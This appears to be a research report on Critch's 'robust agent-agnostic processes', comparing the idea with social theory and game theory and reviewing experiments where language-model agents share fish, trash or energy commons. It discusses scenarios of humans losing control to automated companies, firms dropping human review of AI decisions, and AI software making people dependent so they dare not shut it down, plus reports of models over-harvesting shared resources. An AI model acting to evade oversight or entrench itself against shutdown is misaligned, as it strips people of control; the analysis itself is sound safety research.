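The Cynefin Co's *Comfort & resilience* (2021) illustrates the difference between robustness and resilience with two brands of hiking jacket. Gore-Tex is robust because its membrane keeps the rain out, while Páramo is resilient because it can let some water in but moves it back out. Critch's walking group is more like the Páramo jacket, since a walker wanders off before she returns.

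The distinction affects what someone should do about a harmful process. A strong enough intervention might end a process that is merely hard to change, but even a strong intervention achieves little if it is temporary and the process recovers afterward. For example, a company that paused automation for six months might spend the next six catching up with its rivals, and by the end of the year the industry would look much as it would have without the pause.

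Either word also needs a description of the disturbance. One message in *possible new IAB programme on Internet resilience*, an IETF mailing-list discussion among internet engineers, points out that a system can be robust to one thing and not to another. A network with many spare links can survive broken cables but may fail when traffic increases. Critch's walking group can handle one distracted member but might give up if everyone got hungry outside a different restaurant.

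### Two ways to intervene

Someone who blames the extinction on the companies and AI systems involved would try to change what those agents want. Critch gives the example of ensuring that they all have strong preferences against human marginalization and extinction. Someone who blames competitive pressure would try to reduce it to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways for the agents to deal with each other.

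Critch compares these two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different terms. He calls both interventions valuable, complementary and "arguably necessary".

Suppose a company's board holds a weekly meeting to review the decisions of its automated chief executive. The meeting delays those decisions, which costs the company $10 million a year in lost business while its rivals skip such meetings. The owners value the review at $6 million, so they cancel it. They would keep it if they valued it at more than $10 million. They would also keep it if a law required every company to hold the same meeting and the cost fell to $2 million because rivals could no longer get ahead by skipping it.

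Each approach has a weakness that the other can help with. Changing preferences fails if even a few companies don't care about the review, since they can take business from those that do. Reducing the pressure doesn't give anyone a reason to use the extra time well, so a board that didn't value the review could hold the meeting without learning anything.

Even so, the claim that both are necessary is a little too strong. A reader summarizing the post for a newsletter wrote that the story would stop being plausible if people eliminated or greatly reduced either the failure of intent alignment or the failure to coordinate, and Critch agreed. A complete solution to either problem might therefore be enough, but nobody expects one, which is the best reason to work on both.

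Clothing retailers have tried to change the pressure on their whole industry. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a factory safety agreement that H&M and other European retailers made after the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. Outside arbitrators could enforce the agreement. A retailer that pays for safer factories when its competitors don't has higher costs than they do. If they all have to pay, each loses much less by doing so, and the arbitrators give each retailer some reason to believe that the others will keep their promises.

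Critch says more work is needed to determine how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what evidence would convince the people in it that a new arrangement is more cooperative. Without answers, people can aim to reduce competitive pressure but can't tell how far to go. Some competition is also worth keeping, including the competition that makes medicine cheaper.

### Processes worth keeping

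A RAAP can be good for people. Critch gives regulatory markets as an example. Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, a government decides what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators. Every carmaker must hire one of them but can choose which one and switch later.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) explains that the regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they deliver, because each must meet the government's standard to keep its license. If one fails, the government can suspend or revoke its license, and its customers have to hire another regulator. The process is meant to keep cars safe whichever regulators are in business, so it would be robust and agent-agnostic.

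It could also work across borders without a treaty. In one of Hadfield and Clark's hypothetical examples, seven regulators test facial recognition software for fairness in different ways. Canada licenses all seven, Japan six and the United Arab Emirates four. A software company that hires a regulator licensed in all three countries can sell in each of them, although each country keeps its own standard. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with an attempt to harmonize medical device rules that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years, largely because countries couldn't coordinate the changes to their laws.

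The weak point is the government's test. Suppose one regulator charges $2 million and finds most dangerous faults, while another charges $1 million and misses them. The cheaper regulator loses its license if the government notices, but otherwise it wins the market, and competition makes cars less safe. Clark and Hadfield warn of this kind of danger, citing the role of credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis.

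*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model regulatory markets. It assumes a single outside government with enough power to make AI companies work with a regulator. A regulatory market can therefore survive losing a regulator much more easily than losing a competent government.

Critch's other example is **high-reliability organizations**, which do dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant to find out how. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists their shared traits, including backups, constant training and a culture of vigilance. Staff make many decisions locally, but everyone follows the same central policies and goals.

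On an aircraft carrier, much of the crew changes every few years, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations if something looks wrong. New sailors learn the same routines, and others can catch their mistakes, so the ship's safety doesn't depend on one excellent captain.

Dietterich argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that when people use AI for high-risk work, they and the AI must together function as a high-reliability organization. Critch agrees, and had already suggested in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that theories of these organizations might someday become quantitative principles for delegating work to AI. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies lessons from high-reliability organizations to groups of AI agents.

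Groups of AI agents could lose some of the benefit of backups if the agents make the same mistakes. Two inspectors that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they are copies of the same AI model and miss the same faults. So agents that can fill the same role shouldn't all be alike.

The organizations the Berkeley researchers used as examples also faced unusually little competition. Airlines can't switch to a cheaper air traffic controller, and a navy doesn't lose customers when it delays a flight to check a cable. The routines that keep these organizations safe might not survive in a company that has to compete for business.

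### What has to be shown?

Critch doesn't provide a test for deciding whether something is a RAAP, but his definition and his account of control loops suggest five requirements:

1. The outcome is specific enough that one could tell if it didn't happen.
2. The outcome stays the same when different agents fill the roles.
3. The process recovers from a stated kind of interference with some of the agents.
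4. An identifiable control loop causes the recovery.
5. Weakening the loop changes the outcome more than replacing an agent does.

Critch counts the race to the bottom on AI safety standards as a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) because any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. The race might lead companies to halve the time they spend testing a model before release. This outcome plausibly doesn't depend on which companies are involved if they all face the same customers and investors.

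The third and fourth are easy to misjudge. Suppose ten companies each test their models for 20 days. One starts testing for 28 days, loses customers, and closes half the gap with the others each year. It tests for 24 days after one year, 22 after two and 21 after three. A control loop has pulled the company back toward the industry norm, but the norm is still 20 days. In a race to the bottom, a company that cuts its testing to 19 days must also gain enough that the others follow, and then some company must gain by cutting to 18.

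Self-driving cars provide mixed evidence. Uber had reduced the safety staff in each test car from two people to one before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. As Clark and Hadfield note, it then suspended its self-driving program. Its rivals continued, and Waymo opened a paid service in Phoenix that December, so self-driving car development was robust to Uber's absence. But when Uber resumed testing the same month, it put two people in each car again, so competition hadn't forced it to return with lower standards.

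Critch also cites Will Hunt, who found historical precedents for races to the top and the middle and argued that competition probably works differently across industries. A race to the bottom is most likely where customers can't judge safety and someone else suffers the harm. Airlines have more reason to be careful, because a crash frightens their own passengers. The fifth requirement suggests a way to check whether competition is reducing testing times in AI. If one company's voluntary promise failed to keep testing times up, but a law that applied to every company then succeeded, that would be good evidence that competition was the cause.

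The second flash war, in which people retaliate on orders after a false alarm, fails the test if we take the outcome to be nuclear war. Critch says both of his flash wars share a RAAP, "the deterrence of major threats with major threats". Deterrence did keep both sides heavily armed under many different leaders during the Cold War, because each built more weapons when it feared falling behind. But it mattered a great deal that Stanislav Petrov was on duty during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, because a more obedient officer might have passed on the warning as real. Once Petrov had dismissed it, no control loop pushed the two countries back toward war.

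## How does the concept compare with theories of structure and agency in social science?

Social scientists have argued for more than a century about whether outcomes come from people's choices or from the positions they occupy. They call people's ability to choose **agency**, and the positions, rules and resources around them **structure**. Both mattered in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov doubted a Soviet satellite warning of a missile attack, because a schoolteacher with the same doubts couldn't have affected the outcome.

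Suppose Harbor Bank, one of the banks in Critch's story 1c, has 40 employees who check large payments, which takes about four hours per payment. Its biggest customers are automated companies that want payments to go through in a second. The bank replaces the 40 people with software and keeps the customers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch writes that competitive pressure leads to the same result whether banks automate themselves or automated alternatives replace them. On this view, the bank's position in the market explains most of what happened, though many sociologists would attribute more of it to the directors' decisions.

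### Fields

Critch borrows the idea of a field from sociology, which borrowed it from physics. Iron filings near a magnet move differently depending on where they lie, although nothing touches them. In *What Is Field Theory?* (2003), the sociologist John Levi Martin similarly explains people's behavior by their position relative to others. A bank's head of risk feels pulled toward saying no and its head of sales toward saying yes, and each might soon adopt the other's opinions if they exchanged jobs.

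Martin (2016), in *Field Theory and Self-Organization*, observes that most theories of unplanned order come from economics or biology, and offers field theory as an alternative. Critch's account of competition has elements of all three. Companies respond to prices (economics), slow companies disappear (biology), and a company's place in the market determines how much pressure it faces (field theory).

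Critch's other source is *A Theory of Fields* (2012), in which Fligstein and McAdam describe fields as mid-sized social orders, larger than a single relationship and smaller than a society. *Strategic action fields* (2012), a review of their theory, lists its main parts, which include incumbents, challengers, "governance units" that oversee the rules, and the wider environment. In banking, the incumbents might be five large banks, and the governance unit might be a clearing house they own that sets the rules for payments between banks. If Harbor Bank is small, it is a challenger.

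Critch connects this theory to his own in one sentence: "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs." By mechanisms he means the rules under which agents interact. For example, payment rules would create a field in which banks compete, and that field would lead to automation whichever banks were in it.

But fields also produce mechanisms. Fligstein and McAdam describe people with unequal resources competing for advantage, and the rules are among the things they fight over. The five large banks, for example, could get their clearing house to delay every large payment by two hours until their own software was ready. This matters for Critch's remedy because a regulator who designs better rules then has to defend them against the companies with the most reason to change them.

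Governance units also make fields robust in a way that competition doesn't. *Organizations and strategic action fields* (2013) uses them to explain how organizations can stay stable for generations even though their members pursue their own strategies. Goldstone and Useem (2012), in *Putting Values and Institutions Into Strategic Action Fields*, add that these units nearly always help preserve incumbents' advantages. If incumbents had more to lose from automation, a field could therefore resist it as strongly as Critch expects markets to promote it.

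Another problem with the claim that fields cause RAAPs is that Fligstein and McAdam think individuals matter. Goldstone and Useem explain that success in Fligstein and McAdam's theory depends on social skill, which includes intelligence and empathy. A persuasive head of the clearing house might get twenty banks to keep human checks when a clumsy one would fail. If so, the process isn't agent-agnostic. Critch describes fields as explaining behavior by structure "rather than freedom or chance", which fits Martin's magnets better than Fligstein and McAdam's skilled organizers.

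### Where structures come from

In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that structure exists only through what people do. It consists of rules and resources that people use when they act and renew by using them. English speakers, for example, rely on the rules of English and keep those rules in existence by speaking it. Giddens called this process structuration. Fligstein notes that his theory of social skill resembles Giddens's ideas.

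When Harbor Bank automates, it follows an expectation that payments should be instant and strengthens that expectation for the next bank. Giddens also stressed that people understand a good deal about what they are doing and could usually act differently. Four hours is slow only compared with what customers consider normal. House buyers may wait days for the money to clear and regard the wait as a sensible precaution. The RAAP concept does not account for meanings like these, although they partly determine how much business a slow bank loses.

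Margaret Archer, another sociologist, objected that Giddens had merged structure and agency so completely that nobody could study how either affects the other. One of her examples was literacy in Cuba after the revolution. If people who can read teach those who can't, the number of readers at the start limits how fast literacy can spread, and that number depends on schools that earlier governments ran. The teachers inherit a literacy rate that they can then change.

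Archer therefore separated the two by time. People inherit a structure, act within it, and leave it changed or largely unchanged for those who follow. Harbor Bank inherited customers who could still wait four hours. A bank facing the same decision five years later may inherit customers who have reorganized their factories around instant payment, and may find that nobody still trains people to check payments by hand.

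Archer's cycle accounts for change better than Critch's control loop does. The loop pushes in one direction throughout, so it explains why automation continues but offers little explanation of how the pressure began or when it might weaken. Archer's cycle draws attention to the periods when people can still change what the next group will inherit.

In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), James Coleman wanted any claim that one large-scale fact causes another to be explained through individuals. He illustrated this with Max Weber's argument that Protestantism encouraged capitalism. Supporting that argument means showing how religious doctrine affected people's values, how those values affected their work, and how the work of many people added up to a new kind of economy.

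Critch claims that competition removes people from control. His stories explain convincingly how competition shapes individual decisions, since directors who fear losing customers have an obvious reason to automate. They are less convincing about whether thousands of these decisions would add up to a loss of control. If every bank automated its payments, a central bank might still be able to stop them all by closing the system through which banks settle their debts to each other. Critch would need to explain why the people at the central bank couldn't or wouldn't do this.

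An explanation could satisfy Coleman by describing a typical director in a typical bank. It wouldn't have to predict which bank goes first, so it could still be agent-agnostic.

### Would another bank have done it?

The closest match to Critch's idea comes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule breaks the glass, but if that one had missed, another would have hit soon afterward. The water's temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule would break it. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the temperature a **program explanation**, because the temperature ensures the result roughly as a computer program does, without directly breaking the glass.

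*Structural Explanation in Social Theory* (2023), a reissue of a 1992 essay, applies the idea to society. One of its examples is the fall in Western birth rates during the twentieth century. No couple decided to lower the birth rate, and it would have fallen even if many particular couples had made different decisions.

In the banking case, the demand for instant payments corresponds to the temperature in Jackson and Pettit's example, and Harbor Bank corresponds to the molecule. If the bank's directors had voted no, a rival or a digital currency would have taken the business. This is almost exactly what Critch means by "agent-agnostic". Jackson and Pettit worked out the idea about thirty years before Critch, who doesn't cite them.

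The concept of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) adds robustness to the idea of a program explanation. A program explanation of why a flask cracked doesn't imply that the flask would crack again if someone repaired it, whereas a RAAP recovers from interference.

However, Jackson and Pettit's version is more exact about the alternatives. To use it, one has to say what else could have happened and check that each possibility leads to the same result. Suppose Harbor Bank's customers would otherwise have moved to a digital currency that hides who is paying whom. Payments would become automatic in either case, but auditors could still read the records if the bank handled them. Competition would then explain why payments were automated, but not why governments lost track of them.

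A structure can make the directors' wishes irrelevant, because a reluctant bank loses its customers. It can also change those wishes, for instance if banks promote people who admire speed until nobody on the board sees any reason to wait. Critch's suggestion of giving agents strong preferences against human extinction would help more in the second case.

Philosophers disagree about whether structures are themselves causes. In Jackson and Pettit's example, a molecule breaks the glass, and the temperature only guarantees that some molecule will. Ross, in *What is social structural explanation?*, argues that structures such as public policies and economic systems can be causes. On either view, someone trying to prevent a production web could test a structure's role in much the same way, by changing the structure and seeing whether the outcome changes.

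### Does competition supply a feedback mechanism?

The philosopher Jon Elster criticized social scientists for explaining things by their benefits. A Marxist might say that prejudice among workers exists because it divides them and so helps their employers. Even if prejudice does help employers, that doesn't explain why workers are prejudiced. Elster held that a benefit explains a pattern of behavior only under five conditions:

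1. The pattern really produces the benefit.
2. The benefit goes to some identifiable group.
3. The people who produce the pattern don't intend the benefit.
4. The group that benefits doesn't recognize the benefit, or doesn't know what causes it.
5. The benefit keeps the pattern going through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

Most functional explanations fail the last condition because nobody can describe the feedback loop. Explanations based on competition meet it easily. For example, automation makes Harbor Bank faster, the faster service keeps its customers, and their fees pay for more automation.

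Harbor Bank fails the third and fourth conditions, though, because its directors automated in order to keep those customers. Their purpose explains the automation without a theory of functions. Nobody intended for people to lose control of the economy, but that loss isn't part of the competitive loop, since a company gains customers by being fast, whether or not anyone can still control it.

In another loop in Critch's story, the companies sell food so cheaply that people close their own farms. People then depend on the companies and don't dare to shut them down, so the companies go on selling cheap food and more farms close. This loop comes much closer to meeting all five conditions, provided that the companies' software has no information about how dependence protects it. If the software cut prices in order to become indispensable, Elster would call that a strategy.

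A monopoly could benefit from the dependence loop just as much as competing firms could, so reducing competitive pressure would leave the loop in place. This is a serious gap in Critch's proposed remedy. A government would also have to keep some farms and banks that people could run themselves.

### Accidents and structural risk

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however competent the staff, in systems with two properties. The parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee, and the system is **tightly coupled**, meaning that each step follows so quickly or inevitably from the last that nobody can intervene.

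Harbor Bank's four-hour check provided slack, because it gave someone time to notice if a faulty program added three zeros to a payment. Once payments take a second, the company that receives the money may spend it before anyone notices the mistake.

Critch suggests that building tightly coupled systems is itself a RAAP, because people often fix the problems these systems cause by coupling them more tightly. After the faulty payment, the bank might install software that automatically freezes suspicious accounts. If the software froze a steel company's account, the company might miss an electricity bill and be cut off by the power company's software. Each fix creates a problem that leads to another fix, without any competition. The suggestion is a good one, but the pattern doesn't always hold. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading, which loosened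 the coupling.

Critch recommends learning from both Perrow and high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, but doesn't mention that many scholars treat the two schools as rivals. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations think good management and plenty of backups can prevent nearly all serious accidents. Perrow thought backups made systems harder to understand, and that people should abandon some technologies. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views using near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow.

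Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's idea of structural risk is broader than any of this. In 2019 they argued that people usually sort dangers from AI into accidents and misuse, which directs attention to whoever made the mistake or meant the harm. They wanted people to also consider how technology changes the situation everyone is in, for example by making defense look like attack or by creating new trade-offs between private gain and public harm. They added that the situation in turn affects which technology people build.

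Critch criticizes accounts of structural risk for paying little attention to the control loops that keep a dangerous process going. That is fair, but a structural risk doesn't need a loop. For example, if AI made submarines much easier to find, a country that relies on hiding them to deter a nuclear attack might panic in its next crisis, and whether war followed could depend on one officer.

### What if the bank refused?

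All these theories can explain why Harbor Bank automated. Their differences are easier to see in a case where the directors vote no and keep their 40 employees.

| Theory | What someone using it would expect after a refusal |
|---|---|
| RAAP | Customers leave until the bank automates or shrinks |
| Fields (Fligstein and McAdam) | A large bank may get the rules changed to slow its rivals; a small one can't |
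| Structuration (Giddens) | Other banks may follow if customers come to see human checks as part of good banking |
| Archer's cycle | Refusal may work early, but not once customers have reorganized around instant payment |
| Coleman | No prediction until someone shows how many customers would actually move |
| Program explanation | Somebody automates the payments, whatever happens to this bank |
| Elster | Automation continues only while faster banks earn more and spend it on further automation |
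| Perrow | The bank avoids fast-moving errors and may win customers after a rival has one |
| Structural risk | Little changes unless something alters the trade-off that all banks face |

The main disagreement is over whether one bank's refusal can change the outcome for everyone. Critch would expect it to make little difference. Fligstein and McAdam would expect the effect to depend on how powerful the bank was, and Archer would expect it to depend on when the bank refused. Someone could test this by comparing the effects of refusals by large and small banks, and of early and late refusals.

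European banking offers a partial test. Banks launched a scheme for ten-second euro transfers in 2017, but only about 11% of euro transfers were instant at the start of 2022. In 2024 the European Union passed a law requiring banks to offer instant transfers. Payments did get faster, as Critch would expect, but competition alone had brought change slowly, and much of the pressure came from government. That fits Fligstein and McAdam's account of rules and incumbents fairly well. Competition could matter more in a production web, because automated companies might tolerate delays far less than the people and ordinary businesses that were using those banks.

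### Who decides what counts as good?

Critch says little about power in his account of competition, but his collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert had written about it. In February 2021, a month before Critch's post, CHAI's *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper* (2021) announced Gilbert's work on the political economy of reinforcement learning, which used self-driving cars as the example. Gilbert develops the argument in his dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (2021).

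Gilbert starts from the **reward hypothesis**, the idea that intelligent behavior consists of maximizing a single number over time. To train a car this way, someone must decide what raises or lowers that number. Suppose the car arrives on time without accidents but keeps running over bits of glass and plastic. Its designers could send it down cleaner streets, improve its vision or give it a tougher chassis. The company could also press the city to clear the streets, or to keep homeless people away from profitable routes. These choices burden different people, and the reward hypothesis provides no way to decide which is right.

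If one company runs all the cars in a city, it effectively decides what good driving means there. Gilbert regards this as monopoly power over public roads. The company can account for pollution and congestion in the number it maximizes before anyone complains about them, which sounds responsible but makes its decisions harder for regulators to understand. Harbor Bank's software would involve a similar choice, because somebody has to decide how many honest customers' payments it may block to stop one fraud. The customers may never learn about that decision.

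This is also a problem for Critch's plan to prevent harmful RAAPs through mechanism design. Gilbert objects that designing incentives for people assumes that everyone already agrees on the goal, and so avoids the political question. Critch's remedy depends on answers to questions such as how much competition is tolerable or how many jobs a bank should keep, and people disagree about these even though nearly everyone agrees that humanity should survive. In a later white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert and three colleagues propose that designers document what their systems optimize and why, which would at least show people which choices they might dispute.

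Gilbert discussed power again in the comments on Critch's post. A reader called MaxRa suggested that Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* might describe a RAAP. In the book, governments try to gain power and civil society tries to control them. Successful societies stay in a narrow corridor where the two grow stronger together.

Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, agreed that the RAAP concept was meant to capture relationships between parts of society. He thought it was more about markets and states than about individual liberty, and he rejected the idea that Enlightenment values lead naturally to a steady state in which liberty is guaranteed. Acemoglu and Robinson also reject that idea, since they think liberty is rare and lasts only while people keep struggling for it. Gilbert said he didn't know their book's argument in detail. MaxRa replied that by the power of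 society Acemoglu and Robinson probably meant the influence of civil society in general, but was unsure where markets fit in.

The corridor isn't a very robust process, because a society can leave it on either side and become a despotism or fall into disorder. But it has a second force that grows along with the first, which Critch's stories lack. In story 1c, the banks automate and the auditors mostly ask for longer reports. If the auditors also had software that could check a million payments a day and stop the suspicious ones, Harbor Bank could replace its 40 employees without making its payments harder for the government to control.

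## Does the concept explain more than incentives and equilibria do?

A skeptic could say that "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP) is just a new name for a bad equilibrium. Economists have long known that people who each do what is best for themselves can end up with a result none of them likes. Critch partly agrees, writing in the comments on his post that it would have been clearer to call the problem a "bargaining failure" at more points in the stories.

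A game between two firms is enough to make the skeptic's case. The game below is this report's own example, not Critch's. Each firm decides whether people will keep reviewing its software's decisions. Review takes time, so a firm that drops it wins business from a firm that keeps it. Each cell gives firm A's profit, then firm B's.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
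| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Dropping review is therefore **dominant**, meaning that it earns A more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms drop review and each earns 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. This is the game's only **Nash equilibrium**, a set of choices from which neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone.

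The result is agent-agnostic because swapping the firms doesn't change it. It is also robust, because if a court orders A to restore review for a year, A earns 1 instead of 2 and drops review again when the order expires.

Critch's two remedies can also work together. Dropping review raises a firm's payoff by 1, so a fine of 0.6 alone won't stop the firm. If the owners also value review at 0.6, the fine and the lost value add up to 1.2, which is more than the firm gains by dropping it.

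But the result depends on the firms playing only once. If they compete every year, each can promise to keep review for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the promise gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, since both firms then drop review for good. Breaking the promise doesn't benefit a firm that values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. Dropping review every year is still an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on how patient the firms are and what they expect of each other.

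Calling a process agent-agnostic is therefore a stronger claim than saying that a bad equilibrium exists. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why patient firms wouldn't do better than impatient ones.

### When the players change

An ordinary equilibrium analysis assumes fixed players with fixed aims. In Critch's stories, both change as digital currencies replace banks, companies copy their most automated rivals, and boards lose the ability to oversee their companies' software.

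These changes make it harder to say who has failed to bargain. The owners of the two firms regret earning 2 when they could have earned 3. If software designed only to maximize output later takes over both firms, the result may already be the best possible by that measure. The outcome would still be terrible for people, but they would no longer be players.

Economists also have arguments that don't rely on anyone choosing well. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver has changed course. Alchian thought that firms could likewise survive in a market because they happened to suit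 its conditions. Firms could also imitate whatever had worked for others.

Gary Becker made a related argument in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Suppose each shopper has $100 and spends a random share of it on apples. The average shopper buys 50 apples at $1 each, or 25 at $2. Demand falls when the price rises, as standard theory predicts, even though nobody is trying to get the best deal. Becker applied similar reasoning to firms, which can't keep producing at a loss once their money runs out.

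Both arguments appeared decades before Critch's post and are agent-agnostic in almost exactly his sense. Alchian's also reveals a gap in the production web story. He thought a firm needed only a positive profit to survive, not the maximum profit. In the two-firm game, a firm that keeps review still earns 1 when its rival drops it, so that firm could stay in business indefinitely. For review to disappear, the firms that drop it must also grow faster or attract imitators.

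Suppose there are many firms, and half of them keep review because it is their habit. Each firm competes with one randomly chosen rival a year, and each type multiplies in proportion to its profits. At first, firms without review earn 3 on average and firms with it earn 2, so the share without review rises from 50% to 60% in the first year, then to 70% in the second and 79% in the third. Average profit falls from 2.5 to 2.3 over the first two years. All this happens without any firm comparing its options or choosing a dominant strategy. How fast it happens in practice depends on the size of the advantage, which is disputed for companies that ignore human needs.

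Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) already contained most of the production web story, apart from the AI, and combined incentives with selection. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each pays $300 a month for a filter to keep it clean. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so the others are tempted to follow. Alexander also describes competitions in which those who sacrifice some other value to get ahead prosper and those who refuse die out.

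Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about how societies get stuck. Sometimes the people making a decision don't benefit from making it well, sometimes they can't tell whose information to trust, and sometimes nobody can leave a bad system on their own. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch reads the book as an attempt to draw attention to how society gets stuck with bad RAAPs. But the production web in his story also keeps changing, and each change makes the next one easier.

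### Same rules, different agents

Researchers have come close to testing agent-agnosticism directly by having AI models share a resource and then changing the models while keeping the rules the same.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, five copies of an AI model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishing ends. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

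The choice of model made a large difference to the outcome, even though the rules were the same for every model. GPT-4o kept the resource going for a full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never kept it going that long. These models are now badly out of date, so the rates are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

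Piatti and colleagues also tested whether good behavior was robust. They gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine and then added a fifth whose only goal was its own profit. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the others persuaded it to take less. Their response was also a control loop, but one that protected the resource.

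Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and then replaced the agents one at a time.

| Models in the five seats | Average survival, out of 12 months |
|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
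| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

When all the agents were copies of GPT-4o-mini, each took 20 tons in the first month, and no fish were left. A single overfisher did less damage. If it takes 20 tons and four others take 10 each, 40 tons remain and double to 80, which gives the group time to talk. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed.

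The last two rows are the strongest evidence against agent-agnosticism. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 both sustained the lake for a year on their own, but only DeepSeek-V3 did so when the group included a GPT-4o-mini agent. Two models that look interchangeable in one group may not be in another. Each figure comes from only a few runs, though the differences are large.

The same experiments count against the view that incentives explain everything. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up and the agents have to clear it. The mathematics was equivalent, but GPT-4o-mini now lasted all 12 months, as did most of the other models that had failed at fishing.

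*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) tested groups whose agents began with either altruistic or selfish norms. When the resource grew back slowly, how long a group survived depended on the model, and most models' groups collapsed early whichever norm they started with.

A single agent can also decide the outcome when the agents have to pay for something together. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, nearly always by each paying exactly 2 a round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen tended to pay 2 for nine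 rounds and nothing in the last, and the others had not paid extra to cover the shortfall. Five Qwen agents reached the target in most games when the sixth player was Grok 4.20, which usually paid more than its share.

Incentives explained little here as well. Four of the five models paid about the same amount whether the catastrophe was unlikely or certain. Four of the five also paid when its probability was zero and paying could only cost them money.

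### A reserve that every model drained

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks much better for Critch. Four copies of a model each ran a household that made some of its own electricity and needed another 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 for the group. They could draw it from a shared reserve, which regrew fastest when it was half full, but they couldn't talk to each other. The prompt told each copy to keep its own power on and warned that heavy use could reduce what the whole group had later.

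When the reserve could regrow by at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved it, apart from some very small shortfalls with Gemini. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs. The models differed in how fast and how far the reserve fell, but changing the regrowth rate mattered much more than changing the model.

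Scarcity did not necessarily force the three models to drain the reserve. The researchers calculated what self-interested households would do under the same rules. Households that valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's would preserve the reserve, while those that valued it at 90% would drain it, as all three models did. The outcome depends on patience, as in the repeated two-firm game.

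An outcome can therefore persist across different agents either because the rules leave every agent with little choice or because the agents share a weakness, perhaps from similar training. Only the first explanation supports the idea of a RAAP. One way to tell them apart is to try an agent that behaves very differently. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues let the models reason for longer, Gemini's average shortfall in the reserve dropped from 46% to 10%, while GPT's and Grok's didn't improve. So at least one kind of agent could do much better under the same rules.

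### Letting the winners spread

These experiments leave out the control loop that matters most in the production web. An agent that catches too few fish earns less than its neighbors, but nobody replaces it with a copy of the agent that caught the most. The results count against agent-agnosticism in groups with fixed members, but it could still hold where competition decides who the members are.

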